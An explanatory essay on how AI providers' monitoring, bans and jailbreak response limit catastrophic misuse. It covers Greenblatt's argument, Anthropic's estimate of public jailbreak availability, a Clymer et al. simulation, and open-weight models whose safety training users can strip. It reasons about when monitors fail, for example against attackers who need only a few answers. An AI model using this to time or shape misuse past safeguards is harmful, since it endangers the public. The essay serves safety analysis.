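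Late action is more useful when harm accumulates over time. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a group of accounts behind a dating scam that targeted Indonesian men and had probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. The ban came too late for those victims, but it could still protect men the scam would have defrauded later. A late ban would achieve much less against someone who already had everything needed to make a weapon.

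### Harms that need only a few answers

If one answer is enough, *n* is 1 and the formula gives only *d*. A monitor that catches 5% of requests would then miss 95% of attackers. Greenblatt acknowledged that between one and 30 very good answers might be enough for a biological attack. He doubted that this would help attackers much, but recognized that his argument might depend on it.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that future models may know more than human experts, in which case even a handful of answers would be dangerous. Greenblatt agreed, but thought this might not happen until AI had transformed the world. He made an exception for specialized systems that design drugs, viruses or proteins, and suggested that a person could check every request to them.

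Anthropic excludes most short interactions from its main analysis, though it admits that its protection against them is weaker. Its safeguards would also have less effect on someone who got a useful plan quickly and carried it out over months without AI, and Anthropic can't say with confidence how likely that is. It expects a highly effective public jailbreak to be available at most one day in every five to ten. Someone who needs advice throughout a long project would be without one most of the time, but a single day would be enough for someone who can ask everything at once.

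In one simulation of slower harms by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, which would give a provider that responds within one month enough time. They chose the inputs as an example, so the three months are not a forecast. They warn that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast-moving harms as an open problem.

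None of these defenses applies to a model people can download, and users may also be able to remove its safety training, as *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* points out. In reply to a comment on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Greenblatt said he hoped developers wouldn't release such dangerous models openly.
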